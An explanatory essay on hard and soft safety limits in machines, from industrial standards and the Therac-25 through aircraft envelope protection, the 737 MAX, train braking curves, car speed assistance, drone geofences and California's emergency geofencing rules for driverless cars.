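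A light curtain mounted at the right distance does not protect anyone if it or its relay has failed. Engineers therefore rate a safety function by how often it is likely to fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when someone needed it. They do not count faults that only stop the machine unnecessarily.

For machinery, ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of safety functions on five performance levels, from "a" to "e", and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 3. The required level rises with the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how hard it is for them to avoid it.

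At performance level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour of operation. At the worst rate the level permits, a machine running around the clock would have a dangerous failure about once every 114 years on average, and a company running a hundred such machines would have almost one a year. Such a failure can hurt someone if they need the safeguard before an inspection finds the fault.

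Safety depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on their quality. In a two-channel circuit, if one relay contact welds shut, a second can still cut the power, and monitoring can detect the fault before the second contact fails. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made performance level d with single-fault tolerance the default for a robot's safety controls.

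Failure rates describe worn contacts and ageing components much better than they describe programming mistakes, because software does not wear out and the same error recurs whenever the same conditions do. The standards therefore add requirements for how engineers specify, write and test safety software. Even a safety function with an excellent rating does not protect against a hazard the designer overlooked.

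### The Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target and its filter in position, it hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

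In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register corrections completed within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray setting. The patient received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose in under a second.

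The strong beam also saturated the radiation detectors, so the display showed an underdose. The machine paused and showed "Malfunction 54". Operators saw such pauses often and could resume treatment by pressing a single key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

AECL reserved its stricter stop, which required a full reset, for faults it considered serious. The software selected the type of stop, in this case using readings that the fault had corrupted. A mandatory reset would not have prevented the first overdose, but it could have given the operator a reason to check on the patient before the second.

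The same editing error existed in the Therac-20's software. At the University of Chicago, students who triggered it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, but the hardware protection prevented an overdose. The two machines therefore come close to a controlled comparison of the same fault with and without hardware protection. The Chicago case also shows that an interlock can hide a software fault, because nobody had recognised the blown fuses as a sign of one.

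Correcting that error would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a check of the turntable's position when the counter was at zero. In its safety analysis, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. The eventual corrections included independent hardware to shut off the beam and a requirement that operators re-enter the treatment settings after dose-related faults.

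### Robots that fall when the power goes

Industrial robots also have safeguards outside the program that plans their work. OSHA describes limiting devices that stop an arm at the edge of its permitted space, independently of its control program. A technician who teaches the robot a movement from inside the fence holds a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder in fright. During teaching, the robot may not move faster than 250 millimetres per second.

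A robot arm bolted to the floor has a brake on each joint and can hold its position without power. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly making small corrections. If a category 0 stop cuts power to one that is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres as it falls. This conflicts with ISO 13850, which requires that an emergency stop not create additional hazards.

A category 1 stop looks more suitable, since the robot could crouch or sit down before the power goes off. But crouching needs working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in any of these may have caused the emergency. Designers can keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them, make the robot lighter, or give the crouching routine its own safety-rated controller, though none of these is as simple as opening a contactor.

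Robot standards have only partly caught up. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives more explicit requirements for the reliability of safety functions, incorporates earlier guidance on collaborative robots and adds cybersecurity. The standard grew out of experience with robot arms in factory cells. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance.

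The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires emergency stops on most machinery, with exceptions for hand-held machines and those where a stop would not reduce the risk. The maker of a balancing robot would have to show that the chosen stop makes people safer, not just fit a red button.

If an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisor, the Regulation allows that person only to stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves, directly or through equipment such as cameras. If a machine's software changes its own behaviour through learning, the maker must ensure that the machine stays within the limits set in its risk assessment.

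Manufacturers can normally show that a machine meets such requirements by following EU-recognised standards. The standards' references to the law take time to update. *STN EN ISO 13855* (2025), the Slovak standards office's edition of the distance standard, still matches its clauses to the 2006 directive.

### A wheelchair that its safety monitor can only stop

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, present a prototype for a wheelchair that a distant carer can drive over the internet. The occupant can drive it too, and a laser scanner looks for obstacles. Their design puts the possible commands in a fixed priority order:

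1. The emergency-stop button, within reach of the occupant or an attendant.
2. The safety monitor, which can stop the chair but cannot start or steer it.
3. The occupant's joystick.
4. The remote operator's commands, which count only while they are recent.

Suppose the operator is driving the chair along a corridor and the occupant pushes the joystick to the left. The chair follows the occupant and ignores the operator for a set period. If the scanner then detects something within 50 centimetres in the direction of travel, the monitor stops the chair, whoever is driving. The monitor cannot restart the chair when the obstacle has gone.

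Because the monitor can only stop the chair, a false reading can strand the occupant, perhaps in a bad place, but cannot drive the chair into a wall. The monitor can also miss hazards. Its scanner covers a single horizontal slice, so it cannot detect a downward step.

The tests do not show how often either error would occur. With the alert distance set at 1.1 metres, the scanner registered something nearby in all 1,878 scans with a test object present. It also did so in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were in range.

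The design separates the main computer, which handles video and the internet link, from a simpler safety controller that drives the motors. The main computer sends the controller a "heartbeat" signal ten times a second. If the controller receives no heartbeat for half a second, it puts the drive in neutral, and one second later it applies the brake. To resume, the operator has to open a new session, then release and re-press the control that must be held down for the machine to move.

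At the intended top speed of 2 kilometres per hour, the chair travels 28 centimetres before the drive goes into neutral, and it could roll up to another 56 centimetres before the brake comes on. The laser scanner feeds the main computer, so if that computer crashes, the obstacle monitor also stops working while the chair travels those final distances, up to 84 centimetres in total.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that most of the fault responses, including the heartbeat timeout, exist only as specifications. They tested the sensors on a small chassis with hobby motors and have not yet tried the system on a commercial wheelchair or with disabled users.

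They also acknowledge that the prototype has no hardwired power cut independent of the safety controller. Pressing the emergency button signals that controller, whose software then commands the motors to stop. If the controller freezes with its motor output on, the button may do nothing, even though it ranks first in the priority order. A contactor that the button opened directly would still cut the power.

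## Limits in the control software of aircraft, trains and cars

Software that limits an airliner's pilots has to work while the aircraft keeps flying, whereas the wheelchair's safety monitor can protect its occupant only by stopping the chair. The person at the controls cannot exceed a hard limit but can exceed a soft one by persisting despite its warning or resistance.

### Two ways to limit a pilot

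An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Outside it, the structure may break or the wings may stall, meaning they meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft inside this range. It relies on fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers and the computers move the surfaces on the wings and tail.

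Airbus built hard limits into the A320, which entered service in 1988. Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, which entered service in 1995.

| Danger | Airbus A320 in normal operation | Boeing 777 in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling too far | Bank stops at 67 degrees, even with the stick held fully over | Beyond about 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder |
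| Stalling | The computers keep the wings below the stalling angle, even with the stick fully back | The column shakes and grows heavier, but the pilot can still pull into a stall |
| Overloading the structure | Load stops at 2.5 g (2.5 times normal gravity) with the flaps up | No fixed limit on load |
| Flying too fast | The computers raise the nose | The pilot has to keep pushing to hold the nose down |

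The A320's limits of 67 degrees of bank and 2.5 g of load match. In a level turn, the load in g is 1 ÷ cos(bank angle), which is just over 2.5 at 67 degrees.

A hard limit lets a pilot maneuver sharply without judging how much the aircraft can take. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and the computers will hold the wings just short of a stall, while a Boeing pilot has to find that point by feel.

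Boeing assumes that a pilot may one day have a good reason to exceed a limit. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747, an older design without fly-by-wire, rolled out of control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, which bent the wings permanently, and landed safely. With a cap of 2.5 g, they would have needed much more height to recover. But the incident also supports the case for hard limits, because a limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

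### When the sensors fail

Both designs depend on sensors that measure airspeed and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If too many readings are missing or in conflict, an Airbus's computers switch from "normal law" to "alternate law", which removes most of the hard limits. After further failures, they switch to "direct law", in which the control surfaces simply follow the stick. The 777 also drops its protections in its back-up modes.

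The Airbus A330's flight control software turns off stall protection when its airspeed readings are unreliable. This avoids enforcing a limit calculated from bad data, but pilots lose the protection when they are least sure what the aircraft is doing. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the software turned off the stall protection. One pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the software no longer prevented this from stalling the aircraft. It stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

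The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped at very low measured speeds because the computers classed the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Computers can also accept bad data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers compared the three and rejected the only correct one. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew regained normal control by switching off part of the air-data system, which forced the aircraft into alternate law. Europe's aviation regulator warned that, in the worst case, even holding the stick fully back might not stop such a descent.

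### The 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX move the main controls largely through cables, unlike pilots of the fly-by-wire A320 and 777. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. At high angles of attack they generate lift of their own, which made the nose easier to pull up than certification rules allowed. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

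In an early version, MCAS needed both a high angle of attack and a high load before it acted, and could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to slower flight, removed the load condition and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. With a faulty sensor, the final version worked as follows:

1. The software read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare it with the other.
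2. If that reading was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the software tilted the tail at 0.27 degrees per second. The full 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.
3. A pilot could interrupt and reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, the software started again if the reading was still high. Nothing limited the number of repeats.

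To end the cycle, the crew had to recognise it as a "runaway stabiliser", a known emergency in which the tail moves without a command. They then had to flip two switches to cut power to the tail's motor, and turn a wheel by hand to bring the tail back. Pulling back the control column interrupted a nose-down movement of the tail on earlier 737s, but it didn't interrupt MCAS on the MAX because Boeing had designed the software to work while a pilot was pulling.

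Boeing assumed that pilots would start to counter the movement within about four seconds, by which time the tail would have tilted just over one degree. US House investigators found that a test pilot in one of Boeing's simulator sessions had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and that Boeing had rated the result catastrophic. The company still left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit used the cut-out switches to stop faulty automatic nose-down commands and completed their flight. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The captain countered the nose-down commands more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset them. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

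The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. On 10 March 2019 they did use the cut-out switches. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying very fast, and the force of the air made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. Flight data indicate that the crew switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

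Perez attributes the failure to the whole design, including the software, its sensor, the pilots' role and the certification process. Before the grounded aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and stay off if they differ widely. The software can now act only once for each high reading, and never too strongly for a pilot to overcome by pulling back.

### "Wrong, strong and silent"

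In a 2024 paper, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, an Ohio State University engineer who studies how people work with automation, call automation like MCAS on the MAX "wrong, strong and silent". It is wrong because its model of the situation does not match reality and it cannot detect the mismatch. MCAS responded correctly for an aircraft about to stall, but the aircraft was flying normally. Such automation is strong because it has the authority to move the controls, and silent because it gives the crew no indication of what it is doing or why.

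On the 737 MAX, a wheel beside the pilots turned noisily whenever the tail moved, but it also turns often in normal flight. At the same time, the faulty sensor made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, none of which pointed to MCAS.

Extra sensors do not prevent every such failure, even if a second one might have been enough on the MAX. The computers on the Lufthansa flight compared three sensors and still used the wrong readings. Woods's argument implies that designers should expect some mismatches to occur despite safeguards, and should make it easy for people to notice and redirect what the automation is doing. This remedy has limits, because people can misunderstand the situation after the automation hands over control, as the pilots of Air France 447 did.

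Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose fourteen design rules. Two of them are that technology should defer to people and that it should be no more assertive than its task requires. They also warn that alarms can mask each other, so designers should test each signal together with any others that may sound at the same time. They based the rules on a review of 120 articles and refined them with practitioners, but did not test whether following them prevents accidents.

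### Trains that brake for the driver

A train driver cannot swerve, and steel wheels grip steel rails weakly. A simple estimate of how far a train travels before it stops is:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 160 km/h a train covers 44.4 metres every second. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, it travels 89 metres before the brakes act, and slowing at 0.7 metres per second squared takes another 1,411 metres. The total stopping distance is about 1,500 metres, which is often further than the driver can see. At 80 km/h the same train would stop in about 400 metres.

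Automatic train protection continuously calculates the distance a train needs to slow down or stop, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the European Train Control System does this. Equipment on the track sends the train data on where it must slow down or stop and how steep the line is. The onboard computer combines this with data on the train's brakes to predict how speed will fall with distance, which gives the braking curve. Several times a second, it recalculates the distance the train would need if the emergency brake came on at that moment.

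In one of the agency's examples, a three-coach passenger train runs at 160 km/h down a slope of 1 in 100 towards a stopping point:

- At 2,107 metres from that point, the display tells the driver to brake.
- If the driver does nothing for 9 seconds, the train is 1,707 metres away and above its permitted speed, and the display shows a stronger warning.
- After another 4 seconds, at 1,529 metres, the computer applies the emergency brake whatever the driver does.

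In good conditions, the train could stop in less than the roughly 1,500 metres allowed. At their nominal strength, about 1.3 metres per second squared, its brakes would stop it from 160 km/h in about 760 metres on level track. The train travels another 156 metres while the brakes build up force. The remaining 600 metres or so allow for the slope, errors in the measured speed, weak brakes and wet rails.

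For trains with a fixed make-up, the computer works out the deceleration it can count on like this:

safe deceleration = nominal deceleration × K<sub>dry</sub> × [K<sub>wet</sub> + M × (1 − K<sub>wet</sub>)]

K<sub>dry</sub> allows for variation between emergency stops on dry rails, and K<sub>wet</sub> for the loss of grip on wet ones. M sets how much of the wet-rail reduction applies, from all of it at 0 to none at 1. If the nominal deceleration is 1.0, K<sub>dry</sub> is 0.8 and K<sub>wet</sub> is 0.9, the safe deceleration is 0.72 when M is 0 and 0.8 when M is 1.

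Two organisations share control of this limit. The company running the train supplies its braking data, and the track manager sets M and decides how certain the dry-rail figure must be. In the passenger example, the manager accepts one chance in 100 million that an emergency stop on dry rails will fall short of that figure. More cautious settings make trains brake earlier and run further apart, so the line carries fewer of them.

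The driver does not control the emergency braking, but the limit is reliable only if the data used to calculate it are correct. On trains whose make-up changes, staff enter the braking power by hand before departure. If they enter too high a figure, the computer will brake too late. Stopping distances vary widely between trains. In the agency's examples, one freight train travelling at 100 km/h needs 2,189 metres from first indication to standstill, more than the passenger train needs at 160 km/h.

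Some older train protection systems react only when a train passes a red signal. The European Railway Agency compares them to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

### Why passengers lost the brake

Passengers could once stop a train directly. Perez found that in 1933 the alarm handle carried an instruction to pull it to stop the train, with a £5 penalty for improper use. In 1989 a minister told the British Parliament that London Underground was making modifications to prevent the passenger alarm from applying the brakes automatically (Hansard, 1989).

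A tunnel is a bad place for a train to stop. On the Underground's deep lines the train nearly fills the tunnel, and anyone who climbs down may touch a live rail. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014*, which sets safety rules for rail tunnels, a burning train should leave the tunnel whenever possible. The regulation treats a stop of more than ten minutes as harmless in itself, but as a possible cause of panic and uncontrolled evacuation.

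Under BSI's standard for mainline trains, *Railway applications: Passenger alarm system*, a train stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a passenger alarm, for example because the driver has collapsed. It also stops automatically when someone uses the alarm at a platform.

### Holland Park, 2013

On 25 August 2013 this arrangement stopped a train in an awkward position. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes what happened.

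Staff at the station before Holland Park had reported a burning smell from a crowded Central Line train. Controllers had 73 seconds to radio the driver to wait at Holland Park, but nobody did. As the train pulled out, smoke from a faulty motor entered it and a passenger pulled the alarm. The brakes came on automatically because most of the train was still beside the platform. The train had moved about five metres, and the front of the first carriage was in the tunnel.

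Those five metres changed the rules on opening the doors. With the whole train at the platform, the driver would have had to open them first and investigate afterwards. With part of it in the tunnel, he had to investigate first, in case passengers stepped out beside the live rail. Events then moved faster than the procedure:

- After 22 seconds, someone pulled an alarm in a second carriage. There were seven alarms in all.
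- After 47 seconds, the driver called the control room. He had spoken to one carriage over the intercom and heard "fight" where passengers were shouting "fire".
- After about 100 seconds, the first passenger climbed out between two carriages.
- After about three minutes, a manager on the platform opened one set of doors from outside.
- Just under four minutes after the stop, the driver opened the rest of the doors at the platform.

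RAIB found that the thirteen or so passengers who got out, including children, climbed over the barriers between carriages to reach the platform. Perez instead describes them climbing onto the track. Nobody reported an injury, and there was no fire.

The alarm equipment made the driver's job harder. Each new alarm sounded at full volume, and he mistook the later alarms for the first one sounding again. Pressing the intercom button again would disconnect him from one carriage and connect him to whichever had raised the latest alarm, without showing him which carriage that was. He believed he had spoken to the whole train. His training had covered only one alarm at a time. He left his radio behind when he walked back to investigate, so the controllers, who were watching on their screens as passengers climbed out, could not reach him.

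Preventing passengers from braking the train in tunnels still seems right, because this train was safest at a platform. But passengers then depend on the driver for information, and most of those on this train heard nothing. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, said an upgrade for the whole Underground fleet would have cost more than £70 million, and London Underground weighed that cost against the risk of a similar incident.

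On 5 May 2023 a train stopped at Clapham Common with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. Perez reports that about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. When the Rail Accident Investigation Branch published *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), its chief inspector noted that London Underground had for some years used an earlier incident at Holland Park as a training example. In both cases, passengers had received too little information and acted for themselves.

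### Speed assistance in cars

Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the legal limit, which it gets from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. The European Union has required it in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024.

Small differences in speed matter because they change the stopping distance. According to the stopping formula, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 45 metres from 60 km/h.

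The European rules make this a soft limit. A manufacturer may use a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back or an automatic reduction in power. In each case the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

This caution makes sense because the car may have the wrong speed limit. Its camera can pick up a sign meant for a parallel road, and its map may not show temporary roadworks. If the car then slowed sharply on a motorway, it could cause a collision. European lorries do have a hard limit, generally 90 km/h, but it is the same on every road, so the limiter only has to measure the lorry's own speed.

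In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a stricter rule. His Senate Bill 961 originally required new vehicles to have a limiter set 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) above the legal limit, but the version that passed required only a single visual and audible warning at that speed, starting with the 2030 model year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that vehicle safety standards were a federal matter and that a separate Californian rule would add to a patchwork of regulations. His objection was not about whether drivers should be able to override the system.

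### When a limit should be hard

A hard limit makes most sense where the machine can measure the boundary reliably and a person almost never has a good reason to cross it. Train protection nearly meets both conditions. Even if a train is on fire in a tunnel, its driver must not pass a stop signal and hit the train ahead.

The main problem with speed assistance in cars is that it can misidentify the speed limit. Few emergencies require a driver to break the limit, so better maps and cameras would weaken the case for letting drivers override the system. The need to exceed a limit is harder to rule out in aircraft, because a pilot may occasionally have to overload the wings to avoid hitting the ground. Airbus's hard limits are defensible if they prevent many more accidents than they cause, and judging this requires estimating how often pilots and sensors go wrong.

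There must also be a way to remove a hard limit when it relies on bad data. Alternate law does this automatically if the computers detect the fault, but the Lufthansa crew had to do it themselves by switching equipment off.

A soft limit has to yield to what a person under pressure will naturally do, such as a driver pressing the accelerator harder or a 777 pilot pushing harder on the wheel. MCAS was nominally a soft limit because two switches could disable it, but pilots could not stop it just by pulling back on the column. If a crew did not identify the fault in time, MCAS was as hard to override as any limit on an Airbus, even though it was wrongly pushing the nose down.

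## Limits drawn on a map for drones and driverless cars

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that restricts where a machine goes, whereas flight envelopes, braking curves and speed caps restrict how it moves. The machine's software keeps it inside or outside the boundary. Common examples are a ring around an airport that drones must not enter and the edge of a driverless taxi's service area. Like a speed limit, a geofence can be hard or soft.

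### How a geofence works

An aviation regulator, the machine's manufacturer or a city can draw the boundary. In California, a police officer at the scene of a fire can also draw one. Software usually stores the boundary as a polygon, listing the latitude and longitude of each corner. Zones for drones often have a height limit as well.

The polygon then has to reach the machine. The manufacturer can store it on board and replace it through software updates, or a control centre can send it over a network while the machine is moving. A stored map works without a connection but goes out of date, while one sent over the network can be current to the minute as long as the connection works.

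A drone gets its position mainly from satellites. Many driverless cars also match laser scans and camera images against a detailed street map. To test whether the machine is inside the polygon, the software can draw a straight line from its position to a point far outside and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. Each crossing switches between inside and outside, so an odd number means the machine is inside.

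The machine has to react before it reaches the boundary. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second, responds in half a second and slows at 5 metres per second squared needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop, by the stopping formula used for trains. If its measured position may be off by 5 metres, it must start reacting 35 metres from the boundary.

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, used to program them to stop and hover near the edge of a restricted zone, according to CUAS Hub. The pilot could then fly the drone back the way it came. A driverless car instead plans a route around a restricted area, and may have to drop its passenger off short of the destination.

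A new restricted zone is harder to handle when a machine is already inside it. A drone that lands immediately may come down on a road or in a fire, and one that hovers stays in the path of aircraft until its battery runs low. Leaving is usually best, but it requires a clear route, and a car may have to drive past fire hoses to get out.

### Position errors and old maps

Under an open sky, an ordinary satellite receiver is typically wrong by a few metres. Tall buildings reflect the signals and can make the error much larger. Such errors hardly matter for a zone several kilometres wide, but an error of ten metres can make a car on a service road appear to be on the motorway beside it. If a drone loses the satellite signal, its software cannot tell which side of the boundary it is on. The designer could ground the drone whenever it has no signal, but that would also prevent people from flying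 it indoors.

A drone that knows its exact position can still enter a restricted area if its map is out of date. In January 2015, a DJI drone crashed in the grounds of the White House. Within days, DJI announced an update that disabled flights over Washington and restricted them around more than 10,000 airports. But Fortune (2015) reported that owners of most DJI drones could decline the update and would lose only later features. The new limits therefore applied only to drones whose owners installed the update.

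Temporary zones on a map go out of date fastest. In late December 2024, after a wave of reported drone sightings, the FAA restricted the airspace above 22 communities in New Jersey, according to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*. A drone's map from the start of that month would not have included the restriction.

### DJI stops blocking flights

On 13 January 2025 DJI turned its hard limit in the United States into a soft one. It replaced its own map data with the FAA's and relabelled its no-fly zones "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who approaches one now sees an alert in the flight app but can dismiss it and fly on. DJI had made a similar change in Europe the year before.

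The timing drew attention because a small drone had hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on wildfires, near Los Angeles four days earlier. The collision damaged a wing and grounded the plane while the fires were still burning. According to DroneXL (2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said the company had planned the change months before.

Welsh said DJI introduced geofencing when drones first reached ordinary shops and regulators were not ready for them. No regulator had made it compulsory in the decade since. He added that it "was never going to stop a bad actor", because people could get round it. In a later post, DJI argued that the FAA's data would show pilots more clearly where they may fly, and that the change gave customers more control.

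DJI also pointed to Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position and the location of its pilot or take-off point, so the police can trace someone who breaks the rules. But Remote ID cannot stop a drone, and American rules exempt recreational drones that weigh less than 250 grams. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the drone that hit the Super Scooper weighed less than that.

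Critics focused on careless pilots. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* described the change as the loss of a guardrail, and The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision raised doubts about whether some pilots could follow the rules. Hunterbrook, a news outlet affiliated with an investment firm, warned in *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to buy defences against drones. DJI replied that operators were ultimately responsible and that the authorities had the tools to enforce existing rules.

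The collision is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. It happened before DJI replaced its old system, so the change did not cause it, but the old system had failed to prevent it. The pilot's lawyers later said that he had relied on the drone's geofence and that it had failed. If so, trusting a hard limit can make people less careful.

Welsh's argument about bad actors leaves out the people a geofence helps most, who would stay away from a runway if they knew it was there. A warning helps them only if they read it. DJI's stronger argument is that the old system also hindered pilots with a good reason to enter a no-fly zone. For example, a police drone team with official permission to fly there still needed DJI to unlock it. A system that blocked everyone except pilots with official permission would address both concerns, but the aviation authority would have to send those permissions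 to the drone in time.

DJI could make the change alone because the geofence had always been voluntary. The FAA requires pilots to stay out of restricted airspace or get permission, and it requires most drones to broadcast Remote ID, but it does not require manufacturers to lock pilots out. European rules require several classes of drone to have a "geo-awareness" function that loads official zones and warns the pilot, but they do not require it to block the flight. DJI began extending the change to its remaining markets on 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

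Drone owners had to install an update to get the no-fly zones in 2015, but American owners had to install one to remove them in 2025.

### Who draws the boundary for a driverless car

A driverless taxi has no pilot to warn, so its geofence is normally a hard limit on its driving software. The operating company draws most of the boundaries itself. In March 2026, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, for about a minute. Waymo later enlarged its "Avoid the Area" zone for emergency alerts, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Local officials had little authority over the cars, so Waymo decided the size of the zone.

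A city can plan a boundary in advance. For San Francisco's Fleet Week in October 2026, the city's transport agency announced a restricted zone for driverless taxis along the northern waterfront, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* listed the zone's edges street by street. It reported both that driverless taxis could not enter and that the boundaries were for pick-ups and drop-offs. Companies need to know which rule applies, because a car that may not collect passengers in a street might still be allowed to drive through it.

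State regulators can bar driverless cars from a whole class of road. Waymo had to leave California's freeways on 17 November 2026 under an order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless operations are restricted before an investigation can finish. The DMV can therefore impose a limit before it has established the cause.

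### California's emergency geofencing message

None of these boundaries helps a fire officer whose street was open five minutes ago. For that case California created the emergency geofencing message, which an emergency official sends to a manufacturer to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The legislature passed the law in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The enacted text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), sets these terms:

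- **Who may send it:** emergency dispatchers, police officers and other first responders. The list is open-ended, and the DMV's definition of first responders includes firefighters and paramedics.
- **When:** in an emergency, meaning a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A planned parade would not normally qualify, but a fire at one would.
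- **Where:** the sender can give a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description, using an ordinary means of communication.
- **How long:** the message must give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. An official may extend it where necessary, and the law sets no maximum.

The definition does not require the sender to give a radius. "Fire at Fifth and Mission" could mean the junction alone or several blocks around it, and a computer needs an exact boundary. Unless the sender gives one, someone at the company has to guess how much room the fire crew needs.

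After an official gives notice of wanting to use these messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the information needed to send them. A fire department that gives notice only during a fire may therefore have to use the emergency telephone line that the same law requires.

The law applies only to manufacturers whose vehicles run with no human operator on board. It exempts driverless lorries of 10,001 pounds (4,536 kilograms) or more from the rules on voice links and manual override, but not from the rule on geofencing messages.

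### From a ban to an instruction

The DMV's regulations call the place named in such a message an "avoidance area". The department changed the definition between its first draft, in California DMV's *Express Terms*, and the version it adopted a year later:

| | Draft, April 2025 | Adopted, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from the message | No driverless car may operate in the area | The manufacturer must issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
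| When it ends | When the agency that sent the message authorises travel again | When the stated duration runs out, unless an official extends it |
| What happens if the official forgets about it | The area stays closed | Cars may return |

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft was inconsistent with the Vehicle Code and went beyond what the 2024 law required. The department agreed and changed its wording to match the law.

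The change also has a practical justification, because a company cannot promise to move a car boxed in by fire engines. The draft would have put that car in breach as soon as the zone existed.

But the change also removed the draft's requirement that the agency deliberately reopen an area before cars could return. Under the adopted wording, the restriction expires by itself, so an incident commander who expects a fire to last an hour has to remember to ask for more time while dealing with it. Under the draft, though, forgetting to reopen the area could have kept a street closed to driverless cars for days.

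California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule than the department's definition does. No further cars may enter the area, and any car already inside must leave. If cars violate the restriction, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit, "depending on the circumstances of the incident". A company that passes on the instruction promptly may therefore still face questions about a car that stays in the area.

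### What the two minutes cover

Within two minutes of receiving a message, the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". The deadline covers only the middle of a longer process:

1. An official decides on the area and duration and sends the message.
2. The manufacturer receives it, and the two minutes begin.
3. The manufacturer turns the description into a boundary and issues the direction to its cars. This meets the deadline.
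4. Each car receives the direction and plans a new route.
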